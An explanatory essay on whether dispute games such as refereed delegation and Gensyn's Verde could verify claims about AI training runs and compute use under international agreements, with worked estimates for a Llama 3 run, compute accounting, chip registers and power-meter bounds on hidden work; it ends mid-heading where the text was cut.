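# Could dispute games verify claims about AI training and compute use?

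## What AI agreements would need to check, and the idea of a refereed rerun

A dispute game is a procedure for settling a disagreement about a long computation. Two parties run the same program and get different results. They compare their records to find the small step where the records first differ. A referee, who may have far less computing power than either party, then reruns that step to see who got it wrong. Cryptographers developed the method for customers who rent computing from firms they have no reason to trust. It may also help rival states, AI companies and auditors check one another's claims about how a model was trained or what a data center's chips were used for.

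Research on verification takes its names for the two sides from computer security. The prover owns the machines and makes the claim. The verifier wants to check the claim and does not trust the prover. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party.

### Steps, checkpoints and fingerprints

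A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set in steps during training. In each step, the machines run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in the output, calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and shift all the weights slightly. The optimizer, the part of the program that sets the size of each shift, keeps running figures from step to step, so resuming a run from the middle requires those figures as well as the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of both. Inference is the use of a model, for example to answer a question or write code, and it doesn't change the weights.

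Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored to a fixed number of digits. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

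A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice find two files with the same string. A prover who hands over the hash of a checkpoint therefore fixes its contents without showing them, because a different file produced later would not match. The hash is called a commitment. A Merkle tree does the same for a large collection of files. The prover hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show later that a particular file was among a million, the prover supplies that file and about twenty other hashes, which let the verifier recompute the final hash without seeing the other files.

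### What the parties might claim

Baker and colleagues list rules that states might one day agree on, including safety tests before a model goes into wide use, a halt to work on a model that is too dangerous, limits on military models, and a promise to share access. Much of the checking is the same for all of these rules, because the verifier first has to establish which models, data and code the prover really used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists a mix of things to verify, from the number of chips in use and their energy consumption to the industry in which a system works. The exact wording of a claim matters for a rerun, which repeats all or part of a declared computation.

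*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which set a compute threshold. Enforcing a threshold means checking claims such as "this run used less than X FLOP". Anyone who knows the shape of the model and the amount of data can calculate the FLOP count by multiplication. The verifier cannot see whether that shape and that data really produced the model, but can check this by rerunning the training. A rerun cannot show that the prover had no second, larger run elsewhere, and a cap on training does little unless it covers every run.

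A rerun is best suited to checking the claim that a particular model came from particular data and code. The verifier starts from the declared weights, feeds in the declared data in the declared order, and checks whether the result is the declared model. This would expose a developer who had trained for less time than stated, or on other material. The more of the run the verifier repeats, the smaller the violations it can detect. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A rule about 90% of a leading model's training data is therefore within their scope, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a small amount of computing would be enough to break it. A complete rerun is stricter, because a single altered example will almost certainly change the final hash if the machines give the same bits every time.

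The hardest of the common claims to verify is "these chips only served inference from an approved model", because the prover must show that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss this claim as part of a ban on large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work explains that most chips that can run a model can also train one, so a state that says it is only doing inference needs some way to show it. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, which means explaining what all the chips in a facility did over a period. The data centre keeps a register of its work, the verifier confirms the register (partly by rerunning some of the entries), and the prover then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of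 AI Compute* (2026) also treats compute accounting as the way to prove that certain operations did not take place.

Training and inference also overlap more than the claim implies. Developers use models to write training material for other models, and Baker and colleagues expect this kind of inference to make up a growing part of training. The inference recorded in a log could therefore be genuine and still be part of a forbidden training project, if its outputs were used to train another model.

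Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as declared, whether that work satisfies the rules, whether the declared machines did anything else, and whether there are undeclared machines. A rerun directly addresses the first question, but helps with the other three only in combination with other checks. For some purposes, the first question is enough. If one state has promised another access to a particular model, and the second state suspects that the answers come from a cheaper substitute, only the accuracy of the declaration is in dispute.

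### Thresholds that rest on the developer's own count

Laws with compute thresholds already exist, and they rely on developers to report their own compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in a text consolidated to July 2026, still has that figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information that shows this. Advance notice is realistic because developers allocate compute before a large run begins, as the Act's preamble explains in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Commission may also designate an unreported model on its own initiative, but only if it finds out about the model.

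The count is also imprecise. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers may estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture, but they must record their method and be accurate to within 30%. If that means 30% of the true figure, a provider could acceptably estimate a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 0.98 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Providers must also decide which compute to include. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside the main training run, so an outsider would need to know about much more than one run to repeat the count.

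In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, again relying on the companies' own counts. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A later order, Executive Order 14409, provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service. A rerun could confirm which model a developer had built, but the benchmarking would still be needed to decide whether that model was covered. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also starts with company disclosures, although Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify* that it gives government bodies the power to verify what they receive. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

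Self-reporting has some value. MIRI notes that companies tend to be less adversarial towards their own regulators than states are towards each other, and less willing to break the law, so some of the heavier verification tools would be excessive for domestic regulation. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board says self-reporting cannot replace outside verification, and it is hard to see how it could between rival states.

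### Two accountants and a referee

Suppose two accountants have each added up the same ledger of a million entries and got different totals. They can find an error without adding up the whole ledger again, because each has kept a running total. They first compare their running totals at the middle of the ledger. If these agree, the disagreement began in the second half; if they differ, it began in the first. They then compare at the middle of that half, and keep halving until, after about twenty comparisons, they reach the line where their totals begin to differ. At least one of them added that line wrongly, and a referee can tell which by doing that one addition.

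The same search works on a training run, with training steps in place of the entries and checkpoints in place of the running totals. A checkpoint can be many gigabytes, so the parties compare hashes instead. Each hash commits a party to its checkpoint, so neither side can swap in another unnoticed once the search has begun. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built for machine learning, in which the referee ends up checking a single operation inside a single step. Cryptographers call the general scheme refereed delegation. It guarantees that the referee accepts the right result as long as at least one party is honest.

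The attraction for an AI agreement is easy to see, since an international body with a modest budget could act as referee for a run that took a hundred thousand chips. Reruns do appear in the existing proposals, though in a simpler form. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include rerunning declared workloads, and both Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues have the verifier repeat part of the work. That leaves an awkward moment when the verifier's result does not match. The prover can say that the verifier's machines were at fault, and the verifier can say the opposite. A dispute game would replace this quarrel with a single calculation that a third party could do for itself. (A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct which reveals nothing else about it, would avoid the quarrel altogether, but at a much higher cost in computing.)

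### Six conditions

A dispute game can do this in an AI agreement only if six conditions hold, and the following sections test them one by one. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, because a prover who means to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely, as Baker and colleagues argue about verification in general.

1. The claim names a definite computation. The parties need a program, the starting weights, the data in a fixed order and a stated result. "We have trained nothing dangerous" names no computation at all. "We have trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP" becomes checkable only after the prover has broken it down into a list of declared jobs.

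2. Honest reruns agree. Computers round off, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 from left to right, because each small addition disappears in the rounding, but to 1.01 if the two small numbers go together first. Different chips often add in different orders. Unless the computation is bitwise reproducible, giving exactly the same bits on both parties' machines, two honest parties will find themselves in a dispute and the referee will convict one of them.

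3. The record covers all the machines. The accountants' search cannot turn up a second ledger in a locked drawer. Undeclared compute, work that appears in no declaration, is out of a dispute game's reach in the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one partial remedy: the verifier hashes and timestamps all the traffic in and out of a data centre, and the prover must later match its declared work to those hashes. Data centres that the verifier does not know about remain outside its scope.

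4. Some party can and will rerun honestly. If every party that ran the program is dishonest, as Arun and colleagues point out, the referee still picks one of their results, and it is wrong. A customer in the cloud market can hire a second firm. In an AI agreement somebody has to own enough chips to repeat a good part of a very large run, have the prover's permission to do it, and have a reason to report a mismatch.

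5. Secrets survive the rerun. Whoever repeats a training run needs the code, the data and the starting weights, which are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns and which a rival state would most like to have. Scher and Thiergart would put the work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, and they call this "a tall order".

6. Both sides accept the referee, and a verdict has consequences. A prover may refuse to take part once a dispute has started, so an agreement would have to treat refusal as a breach in itself; Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. They also keep verification apart from enforcement, as nuclear safeguards do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reports apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and it is then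 for the states to act. A referee in an AI dispute could establish that a state's declared run went wrong at a particular multiplication, and the other parties would still have to decide what to do about it.

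## How a dispute over a training run is narrowed to one calculation

The accountants' search works for any computation that a machine carries out in definite steps. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) proved this for a customer with a weak computer who hires several servers to run the same program. Only one of the servers has to be honest, and the customer doesn't have to know in advance which one.

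Let s0, s1, and so on up to sn be the full contents of one server's memory after each step, and let t0 to tn be the other's. Both servers start from the same state, so s0 = t0, but they report different results, so sn ≠ tn. There must therefore be a step that both began in the same state and finished in different ones. A deterministic program allows only one next state from any given state, so at least one server got that step wrong, and a referee who redoes it from the shared starting state will see which. An honest server can never lose this test, because each of its states follows from the one before.

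The referee uses binary search to find a step where the two records start from the same state but end in different ones. This takes about 40 rounds for a program of a trillion steps. If the records diverge, agree again and then diverge a second time, the search may find the later divergence. Either divergence is enough to show that at least one record is wrong, because the records give different results for the same step from the same starting state.

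The servers answer with hashes of their states. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree of the server's memory, so at the end the referee needs only the few bytes that the disputed instruction reads or writes, plus the hashes that tie those bytes to the agreed state. According to *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the work, the method covers any efficiently computable function and works with any sound hash function. The article also gives a second protocol that needs only one exchange of messages but covers a narrower class of highly parallel computations. The team built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers. Blockchain companies later adopted the idea. Because every operation on a blockchain is expensive, they do the heavy computing elsewhere and use the blockchain as the referee if someone objects.

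### From a million training steps to one

Checking a training run one processor instruction at a time would be impractical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that every write to memory changes a path of hashes up the Merkle tree, and training a large model involves an enormous number of writes. Verde, which Arun and colleagues designed for machine learning, therefore works with much larger units. It searches first for a training step, then for an operator within that step. An operator is a standard building block of a model's program, such as multiplying two matrices.

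In Verde's setting, a customer specifies the network, its starting weights, the training data and the optimizer settings, and hires two firms to do the training. (If there are more than two, the firms can dispute in pairs, as in a tournament.) The customer, who knows the whole program, can also act as the referee.

Each firm's record is a series of checkpoints, one after every training step. If both firms hashed every checkpoint, the referee could compare the two lists of hashes from the start and stop at the first mismatch. But larger models take longer to hash. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip and 128 GB of memory, Arun and colleagues needed less than a second to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 66 million weights, about 2.5 seconds for one with a billion, and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. At 15 seconds per step, hashing could take longer than the training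 itself.

The firms save and hash only N checkpoints, evenly spaced through the run. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the interval in which they first differ. Both firms go back to the last checkpoint they agree on and rerun that interval, this time logging N checkpoints within it. The referee then finds a shorter interval for them to rerun, and the process repeats until the interval is a single step. The reruns add up to 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, or 1/(N−1) of the original run. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each firm repeats a little over 5% of its training, and with 100, about 1%. Arun and colleagues round these up to "under 6%" and "under 1.1%".

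Verde does not simply halve the interval each time because the same formula gives 1 when N = 2, meaning each firm would have to repeat as much work as the entire run. Sending the referee a hundred 256-bit hashes at once takes only 3.2 kilobytes, but the firms need far more space for storage. For a model with 8 billion weights, 20 copies of the weights alone fill several hundred gigabytes, and 100 copies fill a few terabytes.

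### From one training step to one operator

The referee now has one training step that both firms started from the same checkpoint but finished with different results. Rerunning the whole step would settle the dispute, but the referee would have to download the checkpoint and have enough memory to train the model. Verde avoids this by dividing the step into smaller parts.

A training step can be drawn as a computational graph, a chart in which each node is an operator and each arrow carries an array of numbers from one operator to the next. Verde's graph covers the whole step, including the update of the weights and the optimizer. Both firms list the nodes in the same fixed order. For each node, they record the operator, where its inputs come from, and a hash of each input and output. The referee compares the lists and finds the first node where they differ.

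In the search for the operator, a firm might supply records that don't match the checkpoint hashes it gave in the search for the step. To prevent this, Verde defines a checkpoint's hash as the root of a Merkle tree built from all the node records of the step that led to it. The list of records that the firm supplies in the second search must therefore produce the hash it gave in the first.

How the referee decides depends on what differs between the two records:

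- If the firms disagree about which operator belongs there or how it is connected, the referee looks at the customer's original program. No computing is needed.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee checks where that input came from. An input from the starting checkpoint must have a valid Merkle path to the hash that both firms accepted, and only the honest firm can supply one. An input from an earlier operator must match that operator's output, on which the firms agree, because their lists are identical up to this point.
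- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee has to redo the operator.

Arun and colleagues estimate that redoing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They say the largest operator in most language models is a matrix multiplication in the attention layers, which relate each word to the others. It can be split into multiplications of a matrix by a single column of numbers, each needing some dozens of megabytes of memory. If even that is too much, the parties can continue the search inside the operator.

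This method assumes that two honest firms get identical bits, which Arun and colleagues achieve with a purpose-built library of operators. *TAO* (2025) describes a dispute game that tolerates small differences. It also narrows the disagreement to one operator, but the referee then checks whether the difference is larger than rounding could explain. A committee votes when the theoretical limits on rounding are too loose to decide.

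Verde also requires the graph to be known in advance. The survey classes it among protocols that assume a computation of fixed size, with every possible path laid out beforehand. Ordinary training on text fits this description well, but training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers fits less well, because the length of those answers is unpredictable. The parties would probably have to record the answers first and treat them as fixed data.

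A follow-up to the original paper, by largely the same team, won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026), and Gensyn, the company where most of them work, has put Verde into a product. But the original paper's experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights on single GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, so the resources needed for a dispute over a much larger run have to be calculated rather than measured.

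### A dispute over a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Developers of leading models seldom publish the figures needed for such a calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives them for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. The main training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second.

Together the chips performed about 6.55 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run would take about 1,610 hours (67 days). Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's own figures, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405-billion-weight model, which is about 1,880 hours on 16,384 chips. Interruptions explain part of the gap, since Meta says only that productive time was "higher than 90%".

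Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 8 million per step for most of the first 2.87 trillion and 16 million after that, which makes about 1.15 million steps. The learning-rate schedule was planned for 1.2 million. One million steps at 5.8 seconds each is therefore a reasonable approximation.

Suppose a prover and a verifier have each done this run and ended up with different models. (The verifier's full run takes a lot of compute, which the hours below do not include.) Each has logged 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps. The referee compares the hashes and finds the first interval where they differ. Both sides rerun those 10,000 steps, which takes about 16 hours on 16,384 chips, and log a checkpoint every 100 steps. The referee again finds the first interval where they differ, and both sides rerun its 100 steps in just under ten minutes, hashing every step. They then rerun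 the first step where the hashes differ, recording all its operators, which takes about six seconds. Each side has then repeated 10,101 steps, or 1.01% of the run, using about 267,000 chip-hours. Using the catalogue's total instead, the dispute would take 19 hours. A side with a tenth of the chips would need about a week.

A checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per weight: four for the weight itself and eight for the optimizer's running figures. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a checkpoint of 1,863 gibibytes, or 2 terabytes, for a model with 167 billion weights, which confirms this rule. A checkpoint of the Llama model therefore takes up 4.86 terabytes, and a hundred take up 486 terabytes, about 0.2% of the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta built for the project. The parties need another 486 terabytes during the dispute. Keeping a checkpoint for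 every step would take about 4.9 exabytes, twenty times Meta's storage.

| Checkpoints per level | Comparisons to reach one step | Share of the run repeated | Hours on 16,384 H100s | Storage during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.3% | 85 | 97 TB |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% | 16 | 486 TB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 4,860 TB |

For a company of Meta's size, even a thousand checkpoints would have taken up 2% of the available storage, so it might well save more of them to shorten disputes. The percentages depend only on the number of checkpoints per level, and a run ten times larger on ten times as many chips would need the same number of hours.

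Hashing takes more work than Verde's published timings suggest. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured, one computer would take about 13 minutes to hash a 4.86-terabyte checkpoint, and Meta's 2,048 servers could do it together in under half a second. But those timings cover only the weights and the optimizer, and Verde's full checkpoint hash also covers every other array that passes through the graph during the step. With 16 million tokens in a step and 16,384 numbers per token, one such array takes up about 520 gigabytes at two bytes per number. One array per layer would total 66 terabytes across the model's 126 layers, and a real layer produces dozens. Hashing them all would take the servers roughly two or three minutes per step. The parties log about 200 steps during the dispute, so this could add most of a working day to the 16 hours, unless they found a faster way to hash.

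The referee's work also grows with the size of the model. In the Llama model, one of the matrices in each layer has 16,384 rows and 53,248 columns. At two bytes per number, it fills 1.7 gigabytes, well above the dozens of megabytes in Verde's estimate. Multiplying it by the data for all 16 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^16 operations. An H100 could do this in a little over a minute, but the referee would first have to receive half a terabyte of input.

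Continuing the search inside the operator avoids this. If the parties hash their arrays as Merkle trees, they can find a single number in the output on which they disagree. That number is the sum of 16,384 products. To check it, the referee needs one row, one column, and the hashes showing that both come from the agreed inputs. The check takes about 33,000 operations, roughly 1/10^21 of the original run, and a phone can do it in a fraction of a second.

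### What a verdict establishes

If the referee finds against a party, that establishes that the declared program, given the declared starting weights and data, does not produce the output the party reported. The finding does not depend on anyone's honesty, because anyone with the disputed inputs can repeat the calculation.

Winning a dispute does not show that the winner's whole computation was correct. The referee checks only one calculation, and the winner could have gone wrong at a step the search never reached. A failed challenge under an AI agreement should therefore not clear the prover. For example, a careless verifier might make its own mistake at step 400 and lose the dispute there, while a false entry by the prover at step 700,000 goes unexamined.

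The game also does not check whether the declared inputs are truthful. This is harmless in the setting Arun and colleagues designed Verde for, because the customer writes the program and supplies the data, and has no reason to deceive itself. In an AI agreement, the prover supplies all the inputs. A dispute game can show that the declared starting weights lead to the declared model, but not where those weights came from. They might be the product of earlier training. An agreement could deal with this by requiring every run to start from random numbers generated by a public rule, or from a model that the verifier has already checked. Somebody who can read the data would have to check it for forbidden material, and the game cannot show whether the same machines did other work.

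A calculation can be wrong without the prover having lied. During 54 days of training, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta traced six of these stops to silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and it may have missed other cases. If one such error went unnoticed halfway through a run, every later checkpoint would differ from the verifier's, and the prover would lose a dispute over a run that it had declared in good faith. The two sides could agree to treat that step as a fault and continue the comparison from the prover's next checkpoint. But the verifier could no longer use its own later checkpoints, so it would have to repeat the second half of the run to check the rest. States would need to decide beforehand how many such faults to excuse.

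The declared program also has to include every change people made to the run. Meta changed the mixture of training data several times, for example to raise the share of mathematical text and add more recent web pages, and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final model. The prover has to declare each of these choices and the exact step at which it took effect. If the prover leaves one out, an honest rerun will produce a different model.

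### From computations to claims about quality

The same process works for some claims about how good a model is. A score on a fixed list of test questions is the result of a computation, so two parties who get different scores can search for the operator where their results first differ. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a product that uses Verde in this way. Often, though, people want to know which of two models is closer to the truth in a field where finding out the truth takes a lot of work.

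*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the idea to this problem. Its example is a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking even one prediction may mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. The researcher can get help from two well-equipped parties, each of which may be promoting a different model. At least one is honest, but the researcher doesn't know which.

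In the simplest version, the researcher draws test cases at random and asks both parties what each model predicts and what the true answer is. Where the parties agree, the researcher can believe them, since one of them is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed value directly and then relies only on the party that was right, so one check is enough however many test cases there are. Suppose the researcher wants a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times the better model's, plus one percentage point. Leaving out constant factors, the parties have to run the models on about 10,100 cases and find the true answer for about 101 of them.

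The problem is harder when the researcher cannot accept that extra percentage point. If both models are very accurate, they may differ on only one case in a billion, and a random sample will probably contain none of these. The researcher needs a fair sample of the cases on which the models differ, and has to rely on the parties to find them through another dispute game. One party states how many such cases there are in total and in each half of the set of possible inputs. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the other party points to that half. They repeat this with the chosen half until one input is left, which the researcher checks. For inputs 100 bits long, this takes 100 rounds. The researcher can use such counts to draw a fair sample and choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly above that of the better one. When errors vary in size,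 the guarantee weakens to a little over three times the better model's error. In both cases the researcher makes only one direct check.

To reach this precision, two parties who know nothing about the models beforehand may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit. The three researchers prove that no general method can avoid exponential work, even for parties who can see inside the models (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain well-known problems are exponentially hard). Some special cases take less work, such as when each model's answer depends on only a few known bits of the input. For a large language model, only the version that tolerates a small fixed error looks practical.

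Agreements that require safety tests could use that version when two evaluators report different results. The evaluators would need to disagree about a question whose answer the referee can look up or measure, such as whether a piece of code runs or whether a predicted molecule binds to its target. No single measurement could settle a disagreement about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

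## From a correct result to an account of all the compute used

A rerun can confirm that the declared program and data produce the declared model. Verifying compliance with a limit on compute also requires showing that the prover's machines ran nothing else.

Different claims about compute need different evidence. A developer who says "we used at least 10^25 FLOP on this model" can support the claim with a rerun, because getting from the starting weights to the finished model takes about that much work. A developer who says "we used at most 10^25 FLOP" is making a claim about everything the machines could have done. A verifier can sometimes check this second claim without learning what the machines ran. Even at peak speed, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 117 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a site with only that many chips cannot have performed that much computation in three months.

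Verifying the claim "We ran this and nothing more" requires both kinds of evidence. The rerun shows how much compute the declared work accounts for, and the hardware sets an upper limit on how much was possible. Any difference between the two figures is compute that could have been used for undeclared work.

### A hundred days on 16,384 chips

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The capacity of a site is the number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that a program achieves. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training.

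Suppose a verifier watches 16,384 H100s for 100 days, and the prover declares only one run, the size of Meta's. At 40% utilisation, that run would take about 68 days. The remaining 32 days amount to 12.6 million chip-hours, enough at the same utilisation for another 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A dispute game can't show what the chips did during those 32 days. The search needs two records of the same program, and the prover has declared no program for this period. If the prover says that the chips stood idle, there is no result to hash, and the verifier doesn't know what to run to produce its own record.

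The figure of 32 days is uncertain. Meta's own total of 30.84 million chip-hours, which includes time lost to interruptions, would leave about 22 days unexplained. A prover whose engineers reached 50% utilisation would need only 54 days for the declared run, leaving 46. A verifier who made no assumptions about utilisation would have to calculate capacity at the chips' peak speed throughout. That would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, with 1.0 × 10^26 unexplained, more than twice the declared run. Real training never gets close to the peak, but the verifier still has to choose a figure below it. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a prover could have achieved, given a workload and a description of the cluster, as an open research problem. A rerun can help if the verifier uses the same kind of machines and times the work as well as checking the result.

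### Work with no fixed amount

Developers plan the length of a training run on text before it starts, but the amount of inference depends on how many requests customers send. A prover who says the chips spent the 32 days answering customers has to produce a log of the requests and answers, and the verifier can rerun a sample of the requests. If the entries are genuine, the verifier can use the log to calculate the compute used. The usual rule for inference is two operations per weight per token, a third of the figure for training. For a model with 405 billion weights, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be about 22 trillion tokens.

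That conversion gives only a loose account of the chips' time. When a model generates text, memory speed usually limits how fast the chip can work, and much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle. A server can therefore generate text all day and perform far fewer operations than it would in training. The log alone doesn't show whether the server could have run other work at the same time.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to account for. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better answers. Most of the compute goes on writing and scoring, according to the essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, and many of the answers carry so little information that developers can leave them out of the weight updates. Discarded answers use chip time but leave no trace in the finished model.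 A verifier who treats the remaining answers as fixed data and reruns only the updates may therefore confirm the model exactly while leaving most of the compute unexplained. The prover could log the discarded answers too, but the finished model would be consistent with any number of them.

For reasons like these, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, treats totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, as too coarse for a serious agreement. It proposes to record evidence of every forward pass (each time data goes through a model) and tie it to a particular machine and time. An inspector could then ask what a given piece of work was for. Instead of comparing two totals, the verifier would audit millions of entries a day, most of which it would never open.

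### Counting sites and chips

The capacity formula starts with the number of chips, so the verifier needs a register of how many exist and where they are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to build and check one. Inspectors can count chips at the factory and again at the data centre. Customs records show where imported chips went. Satellite images can reveal cooling equipment, and infrared images the heat it removes. Some of these methods have long been used elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities, and the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks arms exports before and after shipment.

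Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. At 700 watts each, 16,384 H100s draw about 11.5 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but they expect this to catch only large violations.

Estimates made from outside a country have wide margins of error. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. It predicts that chips would be easier to count than missiles, but that a state could probably move 5% of its compute to secret sites undetected. For a state with a million H100s, that is 50,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, more than four times as much as the Llama run. Baker and colleagues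 propose finding hidden sites partly through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work.

A good register therefore supports an upper limit on the compute used at the sites it lists. It doesn't show whether a chip trained a forbidden model, served customers or sat idle.

### What a power meter can rule out

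A verifier can put its own meter on the supply cable and take readings that don't pass through the prover's software. Every operation takes energy, so the readings indicate how much work the chips did, but only roughly, because some operations use much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this difference on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Of the operations they tested, the ones that used the most energy, in 32-bit arithmetic, took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. The ones that used the least, in 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, took 0.786. The same amount of electricity could therefore power about 25 times as many of these 8-bit operations as of the 32-bit ones.

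They then worked out the largest amount of hidden work that a given energy reading could conceal. Let r_high and r_low be the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden the lowest energy per hidden one. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work at r_high could explain. If the declared work really ran at r_low, the difference is available for something else. Uncertainty about overhead, such as the power a chip draws when idle, adds to the allowance:

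hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

Hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work loosens the energy limit, because its energy use can mask more hidden use, but it tightens the time limit. The most work can be hidden where the two limits meet. If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, r_high is 2.19 picojoules, r_low is 1.10 and r_hidden is 0.51. The limits then meet when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, and the hidden work could equal 1.16 times everything the chip can do in 16-bit arithmetic over the period. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run up to twice as fast. In a test with matched energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues concealed work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for this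 chip lies between these two figures.

The verifier can lower the bound by learning or assuming more:

| What the verifier adds, cumulatively | Worst case, as a multiple of the chip's capacity | Hidden operations possible in the 100-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| A rerun of the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
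| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 8 × 10^24 |
| An assumption that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 6 × 10^24 |

The last column applies the formula to the 16,384 chips, whose declared run uses 27% of their peak capacity, as if the A100 figures held for every H100. This is a rough guide, since Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and give no formula for a whole facility. But it suggests that even with a rerun, a power meter might miss a second run as large as the declared one. The bound overstates how much useful work a cheater could hide, because it allows for 8-bit operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. If hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, as large training runs usually do, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without a rerun and from 0.34 to 0.23 with one.

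The benefit of the rerun depends on knowing the prover's clock speed. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the verifier doesn't know how fast the prover's chips were running, the energy it measures on its own chips may not apply to the prover's, and the bound stays at about 1. No deployable method yet gives a verifier a clock reading it can trust, though an antenna beside the rack might provide one. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. A dispute game could supply that evidence, and the verifier could then use the meter readings to bound how much other work the chips did.

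A simpler solution is available for time that the prover declares as idle: the prover can switch the chips off. A chip without power does no work, so the verifier only has to check that the measured power is zero, provided it can also be sure that the chips have no other supply.

### Signs of training in the current

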